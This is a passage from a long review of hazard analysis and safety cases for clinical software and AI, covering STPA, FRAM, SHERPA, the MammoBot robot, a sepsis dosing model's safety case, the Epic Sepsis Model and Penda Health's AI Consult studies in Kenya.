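The fifth factor includes a hazard that no search for bugs would find, because the rule that causes it works as intended. The rule copies a patient's latest measured weight into the field that doctors use to calculate doses. This helps on the wards, because doctors often forget to enter a dosing weight and VA nurses are not allowed to. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. When a primary care clinic weighs a chemotherapy patient, the rule changes the dosing weight, the chemotherapy plan becomes inaccurate, and staff have to review it by hand.

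In the data on alert fatigue, clinicians override about 90% of alerts, but this figure includes informational messages whose only button is "OK", so it doesn't measure how many useful warnings clinicians dismiss. The study notes this limitation, and a rule owner would need to clean up the data before using them to decide which alerts to remove.

The study's remaining recommendations are to improve coordination with the vendor and to make sure that investigators of patient harm check whether a rule contributed. It cites a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues to show that hospitals tend to find faulty rules by chance. In that survey, 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one decision support malfunction in the previous year, but these figures do not come from the VA. The study makes a good case that the VA would be slow to discover a dangerous rule, but it does not estimate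 how many dangerous rules there are or how many VA patients faulty rules have harmed.

### When the component is a learned model

A programmer can spot an outdated drug code by reading a hand-written rule, but a learned model has no such line to read. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that these models lack a traditional software specification and that their behaviour comes from choices about data and modelling.

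It also becomes harder to say when the component is broken. "The team does not fix a rule when the rule is broken" is a usable entry because someone can compare the rule with its purpose. But a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will miss some cases even when it works as well as expected, so a single missed case is weak evidence that the model is broken. The analyst has to specify a threshold, such as "when the model has missed more than one case in five over the past three months", and someone has to collect the outcomes to check this.

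*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three machine-learning systems. The first, in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn of sepsis in preterm infants before doctors suspect it. The second, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and is meant to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without human involvement. The third is a set of text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The researchers turned the lessons into a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), for people with no training in system safety.

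Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps carried over with a few adaptations. The losses went beyond physical injury. For the sepsis model, they included death or injury, wasted time, and loss of the doctor's credibility and the infant's privacy. For the insulin system, they included loss of comfort and autonomy, and for the storyboards, loss of creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting published lists of harms and the people affected, because experts disagree about which harms from AI count.

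A bigger change was to include the model's development in the analysis. Developers control the training data and the model's design, but they do not directly control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. An analyst therefore has to look for control earlier in the process. Rismani and colleagues drew three diagrams for each system. For the sepsis model, these covered collecting the data, building the model and using it on the ward.

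An easily missed unsafe action in the data diagram is choosing variables that already contain information about doctors' suspicions of sepsis, such as a test that doctors order when they are worried. The data team might do this and produce a model that scores well in testing, because worried doctors are often right. The model would be almost useless on the ward, since its warning would come only after a doctor had become suspicious. An analyst who studied only the ward would see that the warnings were always late, but not that the choice of variables was the cause.

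The same model, with the same code and accuracy, can also occupy different places in the control structure. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls them. In the artificial pancreas, the learned software decides the dose itself. Its process model is a learned picture of the patient that can change as the software adapts, so analysts have to repeat the analysis.

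Jatho and colleagues made similar changes in a study of facial recognition for police. They treated the development team as a controller whose actions include choosing the measures of success. They also expanded the fourth kind of unsafe control action, which normally covers actions that last too long or stop too soon, to include giving too much or too little of an action.

Their medical example was a score that many US states use to estimate a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The public goal was to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the score's target was drug diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. A doctor who sees a high score may refuse to prescribe, and the patient may then turn to something more dangerous. The team reports that it found this mismatch in the first steps of STPA, while earlier researchers needed substantial work to find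 it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because those researchers had already described the mismatch, so the team may have known what to look for.

These papers show that people can carry out STPA on a learned model, but neither measured whether doing so makes patients safer. For the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues relied mainly on a published article and one meeting with a developer, and four graduate students tried out the draft guideline.

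### Objections and evidence

Critics most often complain that STPA gives no probabilities, so its list of scenarios is as hard to rank as a map of the work system. Leveson and Thomas reply that probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not behave that way. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Thomas adds that the safety assessment of the Mars lander relied on methods for finding failures and missed a software requirement that would have helped prevent the crash.

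This reply works well for hand-written rules, since it makes little sense to ask for the probability that a rule contains the wrong drug code. It works less well for learned models, because a hospital can measure how often a sepsis model misses a case, at least while its patients and practices stay much the same. That miss rate is useful to an analyst, even though the probability of harm also depends on whether a nurse or doctor catches the error.

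Leveson and Thomas also suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to. This would hardly narrow the list in the VA study, where five of the seven hazards (counting sub-hazards) can lead to a patient's death or serious injury. To choose among these five, the VA would need to know how often each one occurs. Voluntary tickets and 30-day logs are a poor source for that, so the VA might do best to spend money on better records first.

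It is also unclear whether the VA study needed STPA at all. Many of its scenarios came from interviews with experts, who consistently described the lack of rule ownership as a major problem. A good management consultant might have found the same thing. STPA gives analysts a reason to ask about every action in turn, including those nobody has complained about, and a way to trace each answer to a loss. The silent rule is a good example, because staff are unlikely to mention a fault they have never noticed. But the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of its findings interviews alone would have produced.

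The method also takes effort. The VA analysis had four MIT authors, including the two who wrote the handbook, and support from four people at a consulting firm, yet it covered only part of the system. The VA's own team of three or four could hardly do the same in its spare time. Defenders answer that the analysis saves more than it costs. Thomas describes a project in which experts took under 15 minutes to explain why a controller might make a particular unsafe decision. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that an error found in operation can cost more than 1,500 times as much to fix as one found while engineers are writing the requirements. That figure, from a 2004 engineering conference, is extreme, and a hospital that buys finished software is too late to fix errors at the requirements stage, when fixes cost least.

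Leveson and Thomas also make the stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. They cite talks at MIT's workshops on the method. Thomas lists 14 applications of his more formal way of building scenarios and says they all uncovered critical causes that earlier work had overlooked. None of the 14 is in healthcare, and many are by MIT researchers or students. People who developed a method are also likely to be unusually good at using it.

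More independent evidence is less favorable. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods, checking whether analysts got the same results when they repeated their own analysis and how well those results matched a benchmark. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. If an analyst's second attempt differs noticeably from the first, finding more risks is weak evidence in a method's favor, since some of them may be unimportant and others may still be missing.

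Practitioners have long known about the problem. Jatho and colleagues say that the results of STPA depend much more on the team's experts than the results of a conventional safety analysis do. Rismani and colleagues say that analysts' values affect the outcome, and warn that a poor analysis could give false assurance. They also note that describing every relationship as control and feedback makes it hard to represent people who make decisions together, as happens in much of medicine.

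Thomas hopes that his four classes will make the results depend less on who does the analysis, although he admits that they take longer to teach. The classes still leave room for judgement. For example, when a network failure stops the health IT team from hearing about a new drug code, Kim puts the failure in class 1, where the controller has the right information, but by Thomas's definition it belongs in class 2. This does little harm as long as the cause is listed, but it suggests that two trained analysts could easily sort the same facts differently.

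Using several analysts may be a cheaper way to reduce the dependence on one person. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested one of the other two methods from the 2022 comparison. Individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their results. The same may not hold for STPA, but it seems likely to, because analysts who overlook different things can fill one another's gaps. A hospital could have a nurse, a pharmacist and a software specialist each list a tool's unsafe control actions independently before comparing their lists.

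## Other hazard methods and the safety case

Hazard methods, like analysts, miss things, so it can help to use more than one. A University of York project tried several on one technology, an infusion pump that would adjust a patient's drugs in intensive care without waiting for a nurse. The project's summary, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, lists the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) and an in-house method from NHS Digital, which was then the IT body of England's National Health Service (NHS).

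*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin through a drip. Without automation, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, programs the pump and changes the rate as blood sugar results come in. An automated pump would read barcodes and program itself. An autonomous one would also choose the treatment protocol, measure blood sugar continuously through a central vein and adjust the insulin within preset limits.

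### FRAM, SHERPA and bow-ties

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM to analyze how everyday work varies. Analysts list the system's functions, such as ordering a drug or checking a dose, and ask what each one needs, what controls it, when it happens and what it produces. Because one function's output feeds others, a small change in one place can alter the work elsewhere, and several ordinary variations can add up to a large effect, which Hollnagel calls resonance.

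Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, modelled infusions in one English intensive care unit as 38 functions. They studied the existing manual work, which the new pump would change. In urgent cases, doctors gave orders aloud and wrote them up later. Nurses sometimes continued an infusion that was about to run out because they expected a new order. In both situations, somebody had to remember to get the prescription written. A second nurse was supposed to check each infusion, but nurses were also supposed to stay with their own patients. Checks therefore ranged from thorough to cursory, and nurses did some only after the infusion had started and skipped others.

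A smarter pump that refuses to give a drug until a prescription exists would match the official procedure, but Furniss and colleagues warn that it could be disastrous in an emergency. Their model also suggests a problem they do not discuss, which is that a device that samples blood from a central vein might compete with infusions for access. The sickest patients may be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, with few places to connect them, and some drugs cannot share a line. Staff also disconnect all but the most critical infusions when a patient goes for a scan, so an autonomous pump would have to handle temporary disconnection.

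The team left out ordinary failures, such as skipping a step or picking up the wrong syringe, because it did not want to treat every departure from procedure as an error. The model is therefore little help in analysing mistakes such as a nurse typing in ten times the right rate. The model also does not rank the variations by danger. The clinical information came from staff on the project team, mainly one nurse, so another unit's map might look different.

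SHERPA is designed to catch the typing mistake. Analysts break a task into steps and check each step against a standard list of errors, such as leaving the step out or doing the right thing to the wrong object. They record each error's consequences, whether anyone could still recover the situation, and how to prevent the error. For the step "enter the insulin rate", the error might be entering a rate ten times too high, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. A second nurse could catch the error, and a hard limit in the pump could prevent it.

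However, SHERPA compares what people do with a correct sequence of steps, so an analyst would probably record "starts the infusion before the prescription" as an error. The obvious remedy is the lock that Furniss and colleagues warn against. Autonomy also shortens the list of possible errors, since the nurse has fewer steps to get wrong. The shorter list could look like progress even if the pump's blood sugar sensor is unreliable. Analysts would have to add the nurse's new tasks, such as noticing that the pump is wrong and taking over from it.

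A bow-tie diagram puts the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on the lines between them. In a bow-tie for the insulin pump, the event might be "the patient receives too much insulin". The wrong rate would be one cause, with the pump's limit and the second nurse's check as barriers. Brain damage would be one consequence, with an emergency dose of glucose as a barrier. Staff from different professions can read the diagram quickly, but it makes barriers look more reliable than they are. The FRAM study shows that the second nurse's check is sometimes a formality. A busy shift can also make both nurses careless at once, and a bow-tie, like the Swiss cheese model, does not show such shared causes.

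A hospital with time for two methods would probably do best to start with FRAM, or at least with observing the work, because written procedures don't provide the accurate list of steps that SHERPA needs or the accurate list of barriers that a bow-tie needs.

### MammoBot

MammoBot is a prototype two-armed robot that holds a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is meant for people with little upper-body strength, whom radiographers cannot support by hand during the exposure. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) drew up the planned procedure with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries, then analysed it with two methods in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*.

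The first was Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which adapts a technique from the chemical industry. Analysts apply five guide words to each step: omission, commission (doing something uncalled for), early, late and value. For the X-ray, "early" means an exposure before the patient is still. The second was STPA, which the team used only for actions by the radiographer and the patient. A radiographer might approve a planned arm movement without reviewing its safety margins. A patient might move before the robot has let go, or fail to say that she is in pain.

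The team tightened all 19 of the project's original requirements and added eight. In the published tables, 13 of the resulting 27 trace to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. STPA alone led to the requirements that someone check how the patient is feeling before each exposure and that the display show whether the robot or the radiographer controls the next step. SHARD alone led to the requirement for a stop command that nothing can bypass.

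Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it because the team divided the work between the methods in advance. A full STPA would also have covered the robot's software and might have produced many of the 13 requirements credited to SHARD. Testing this would require two teams to analyse the same robot separately.

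The combination also has a drawback, because many of the new rules make the robot wait. Before an X-ray, the patient's posture must be stable, the arms must be still, the patient must agree and the radiographer must confirm. Each wait may keep a person with a weak upper body in a strenuous position for longer. The analysis rates delays and frustration as "annoyance", which may understate the harm of a delay for this group. The team plans usability studies and simulations, which should reveal this problem.

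### How hazards become a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers write one because a hospital cannot judge from a list of hazards and remedies whether a system is safe enough to use. Britain has long required safety cases in defence, nuclear power and the railways.

In a safety case, each hazard becomes a claim that it is under control. For MammoBot, one claim might be that the machine will not X-ray a moving patient. The argument would be that the software blocks the exposure until all four conditions hold, and the evidence would be tests of that block. The claim would also assume that the robot's heat sensors can tell when a patient is still, and if they can't, the tests would be little evidence for it.

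Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built part of a safety case for a model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The model was trained on past patients' records by reinforcement learning. In the proposed procedure, a doctor writes down a dose before seeing the model's recommendation and making a decision, so that researchers can see how much the recommendation changes the doctor's decision.

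Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant used SHARD to identify six hazards in giving vasopressors. One was a sudden change of dose, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack. They listed 19 possible causes, from a kinked line to unsuitable training data, and drew bow-ties showing the barriers against them. The argument then runs from the top claim down to this one hazard:

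1. The risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. The team chose "controlled" because nobody could eliminate the risk.
2. The risk from vasopressors is controlled. The matching claim about fluids is marked as unfinished.
3. The risk of a sudden change in vasopressor dose is controlled. The claims about the other hazards are also unfinished.
4. The barriers against a sudden change are diverse and effective. There are six groups of them: clinicians and their training, the infusion pump, and the model's design, data, evaluation and interpretability.
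5. The model's design meets its safety requirements. One requirement is that training must penalise hazardous behaviour.
6. The evidence is a description of the design and the results of a test on the records of 2,160 patients.

The test counted how many patients would have had at least one jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large jump | Share |
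|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as recorded | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model came from earlier published research, which had not tested for this hazard. After seeing the 35% figure, the team gave the model information about the previous dose and trained it with a penalty for large jumps in dose. This is the best argument for the hazard analysis, because the engineers used it to decide what to measure and corrected a dangerous tendency before the model advised on any patients.

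The argument is weaker where the team declares the hazard controlled. The requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit. The team judged that a rate of 8% met it, although that is nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

The definition of a large jump is also very narrow. The model chooses among five dose bands, with middle values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a move between the lowest and highest bands exceeds the 0.75 cut-off. A move from the second band to the highest is a jump of 0.746, which the test counts as "small-medium" even though doctors usually consider any dose above 0.5 high. The training penalty used the same cut-off, so the model could have learned to make jumps just below it, and the published results would not show this.

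The evidence for interpretability barely addresses the hazard. The team ranked the factors that influenced whether the model recommended a vasopressor at all, but ignored dose size, so the ranking can't help a doctor judge whether a large dose increase is sensible.

Jia and colleagues present the safety case as preparation for a pilot study and a clinical trial, and do not claim that the model is ready for patients. They clearly mark the unfinished branches. One strength of the method is that readers can find these gaps, because the argument shows which evidence is supposed to support each claim.

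### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England applies the same idea to health IT through two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for deployers. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021 that complying with the standards required a safety case.

Each organisation had to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee the work. It also had to keep a hazard log, a record of every hazard's severity, causes and controls. The log supplies the material for the safety case, and staff are supposed to update it when the product or its use changes.

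The sepsis model shows why the deployer needs its own safety case. Only five of the 19 causes of a sudden dose change come from the model's design and training. Most of the others arise at the bedside or in the hospital's data, such as when a nurse prepares the wrong dose, a doctor fails to check the current one, or somebody enters another patient's test results. A manufacturer can warn about these causes, but it cannot know how often they occur on a particular ward or whether the controls work there.

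In practice the division may be less clear. Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis write in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Digital Health* that many hospitals introducing AI rely on the manufacturer's experts for safety assurance. These hospitals may end up with two documents that both reflect the manufacturer's point of view. The standards also predate most clinical AI. Jia and colleagues say the standards assume conventional software and so fit learned models poorly.

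### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Leveson has long criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. People who set out to show that a system is safe will usually succeed. Leveson promotes a rival method, but the sepsis case partly supports the criticism. The safety specialists who wrote it looked for faults and found a serious one, but after improving the model, they accepted a result that a sceptic would have questioned.

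The other complaint is that safety cases turn into paperwork. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

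Harrison and colleagues list four general hazards of AI in a table, including an incorrect diagnosis and a failure to operate as intended. The table is a reasonable place to start, but a hospital could easily copy it into its hazard log without learning anything about its own wards.

Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases", and he wanted them to be shorter and written by people who know the system. For hospitals, this would mean relying less on the manufacturer and giving the clinical safety officer time to visit the ward. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. Other safety engineers write possible objections, known as defeaters, into the argument and consider the case unfinished until they have answered each one with evidence.

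Defeaters seem the most practical of these for a hospital, because they keep the structure of the safety case and give a critic a specific task. The task can be quick, since anyone who looks at the sepsis model's dose bands can find the uncounted jump with one subtraction. Setting a pass mark before the test would take even less work. If the team had decided in advance that no more than, say, 4% of patients should have a large jump, the modified model would have failed. The team would then have had to improve it again or explain openly why 8% was acceptable.

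## From a correct prediction to a better outcome for the patient

A model can meet its performance target without helping patients. A sepsis model, for example, only produces a score. The score helps a patient if it crosses the hospital's alert threshold, the alert gives staff new information, someone sees it in time and acts on it, and the action works. A weakness at any of these steps limits the overall benefit.

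### A worked example

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 60 have sepsis. Its sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it does not flag 90% of those without it. The model flags 48 of the 60 patients with sepsis and 94 of the other 940. The positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is correct, is 48 out of 142, or 34%.

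The rest depends mostly on the hospital:

| Step | Assumed share | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has sepsis | 6% of admissions | 60 |
| The model flags the patient | 80% | 48 |
| Staff did not already suspect sepsis | 50% | 24 |
| Somebody sees the alert in time | 75% | 18 |
| Somebody acts on it | 60% | about 11 |

If engineers raise the sensitivity to 90%, about 12 patients benefit instead of 11, and even a model that caught every case would raise the number only to 13 or 14. If the hospital instead gets staff to act on 90% of the alerts they see, about 16 patients benefit.

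The example assumes that each patient triggers at most one alert, that false alerts do no harm, and that every patient whose alert leads to action benefits. Its most doubtful assumption is that changing one percentage doesn't affect the others. A better model might catch the cases that doctors overlook, so more than half of its extra alerts would flag cases they didn't already know about. But hospitals often raise sensitivity by lowering their existing model's threshold, which produces more false alerts, and staff may then act on a smaller share of all alerts. If that share falls from 60% to 53%, the gain from raising sensitivity to 90% disappears.

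### Predicting cost instead of illness

The example assumes that the model predicts sepsis. Developers often train a model on something easier to find in the data, as they did with the American risk score that used cost as a proxy for illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined this score using the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

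At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The programme was meant to help the people who would benefit most from extra care. Besides using cost as a substitute for need, health systems assumed that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most. That may be wrong for some patients. Someone with advanced illness may need hospital care whatever a nurse does, while regular phone calls might keep a less ill patient at home. Correcting the score to reflect illness would not show who would benefit most, because that requires evidence of how the programme affects different patients.

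The researchers later retrained the score on a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec. Such problems have become easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the biased cost measure using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. Since May 2025, a US rule has required health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that may discriminate. The government's plans for enforcing the rule were unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*.

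### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using its sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

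Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was accurate for that definition. However, a hospital buys such a model to find the cases its clinicians have not recognised.

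At the alert threshold the Michigan team tested, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Staff would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. Of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis, all but 183 received antibiotics in time anyway. By that measure, staff could have learned something new from about 22% of the correct alerts, compared with 50% in the worked example. The hospital would have had to assess 38 flagged patients for each one it might have treated sooner.

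Results from one hospital do not show how well the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as trained on each hospital's own records and on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, which requires signs of infection and failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and the second did better everywhere. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught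 60% of cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Correct alerts | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

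The threshold does not transfer from one site to another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would miss many of the patients it now catches. The AUC is also a poor guide to how far staff can trust an alert. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts is correct than in Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients and there are more patients without sepsis to flag by mistake.

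The last column gives the median time from a correct alert to the first relevant order, such as antibiotics or a blood culture. A few hours is enough time to examine a patient and start treatment, but a median doesn't show how many alerts came too late to help. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came little or no time before the order.

Some patients become ill before the model can score them reliably. The model needs a blood count during the first hour, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour without having had one. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, as Epic recommends. With them included, the alerts reached about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients, not 60%.

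The new definition does not fully remove the old problem either. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it excludes any case that clinicians missed. Wong and colleagues recorded deaths at each site but did not design the study to test the model's effect on deaths or other outcomes, so the study cannot show whether the better model helps patients more. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

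### Getting staff to see an alert and act on it

Even the second version produces many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. People who receive many wrong or unhelpful alerts start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. Ignoring alerts can be rational when most are false, but it means that a hospital cannot estimate a model's benefit from its accuracy alone, because staff may respond to fewer alerts over time.

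A hospital can silence repeat alerts about the same patient for some hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It can also have a nurse screen alerts before they reach a doctor, as Duke University's Sepsis Watch programme does, although this takes staff time.

It is harder to find out whether acting on an alert helps the patient. Earlier studies link each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths, but patients treated late can differ from other patients, so the delay may not explain the whole increase. If earlier treatment saves one in ten of the patients who receive it, giving it to the 11 patients in the worked example would save about one life per 1,000 admissions. The hospital would have to weigh that life against the effects of 94 false alerts, some of which would lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

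### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied these later steps in unusual detail. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. While the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displays the result as a traffic light. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may click or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

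NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which every step from alert to treatment worked. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. An alert from the tool flagged his fast heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri says she would have sent him home if she hadn't seen the alert. She finds only about half of the tool's recommendations helpful, though she says they are seldom wrong.

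Penda needed several attempts to get this far. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version, and used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically. Penda first had it check the notes as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda eventually had the tool run whenever the officer finished a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis.

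Penda also had to adjust the alert thresholds. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered one. Those alerts were reasonable, but officers would have had to greatly change how they worked to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed that rule. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes and another red alert, and the engineers had to fix this loop.

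Other faults appeared only in the clinics. The tool slowed down as more officers used it, and its advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. It preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer before answering, because even a better answer is of little use after the officer has moved on.

### Before and after active support

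Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study's headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

For the first month, the officers received training but little further encouragement. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could measure this in both groups because the tool also ran in the background for officers who could not see its alerts. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts had made almost no difference.

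In March, Penda began to actively support the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the officers, managers presented cases where an alert had improved care, and each officer learned how their "left in red" rate compared with everybody else's. Some officers had been writing their notes after the patient left to collect medicine, and Penda coached them to write during the visit. The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

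The doctors' ratings also changed. The error rates in the last column are based on Korom and colleagues' calculation of how many visits it takes to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction with active support | Visits with an error, without and with the tool (active support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 28% and 19% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 35% and 31% |
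| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% | 57% and 49% |

Korom and colleagues credit the active support for most of the improvement. It probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much, because Penda was also fixing the software's speed and thresholds during the first month, and officers had more practice by March. For treatment errors, the plausible ranges for the two periods overlap, and the reduction in test errors was slightly smaller in the second period. The "left in red" rate is also an imperfect target because an officer can sometimes clear a red alert by adding a line to the notes without changing the patient's care.

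The doctors rated visits from the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement in ratings may be better record-keeping. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance.

The tool seems to have changed care as well as documentation. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool and hardly changed among the others, so officers with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. But they also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which matters when other patients are waiting.

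Patients' own reports were inconclusive. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In one reported case, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and the reviewers could not tell whether the officer had seen them.

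OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and helped to analyse the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, so nearly all of them had employers that would benefit from a good result. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some of the bias this could cause, and the paper openly describes the tool's early failures. But random assignment and blinding can't prevent bias in the choice of what to measure, and the main measure was errors in the notes, not patients' health.

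### The randomised trial

A trial at Penda's 16 clinics made patients' health the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing the trial or analysing its results. Two of the authors, Korom and Kiptinness, hold stock options in Penda.

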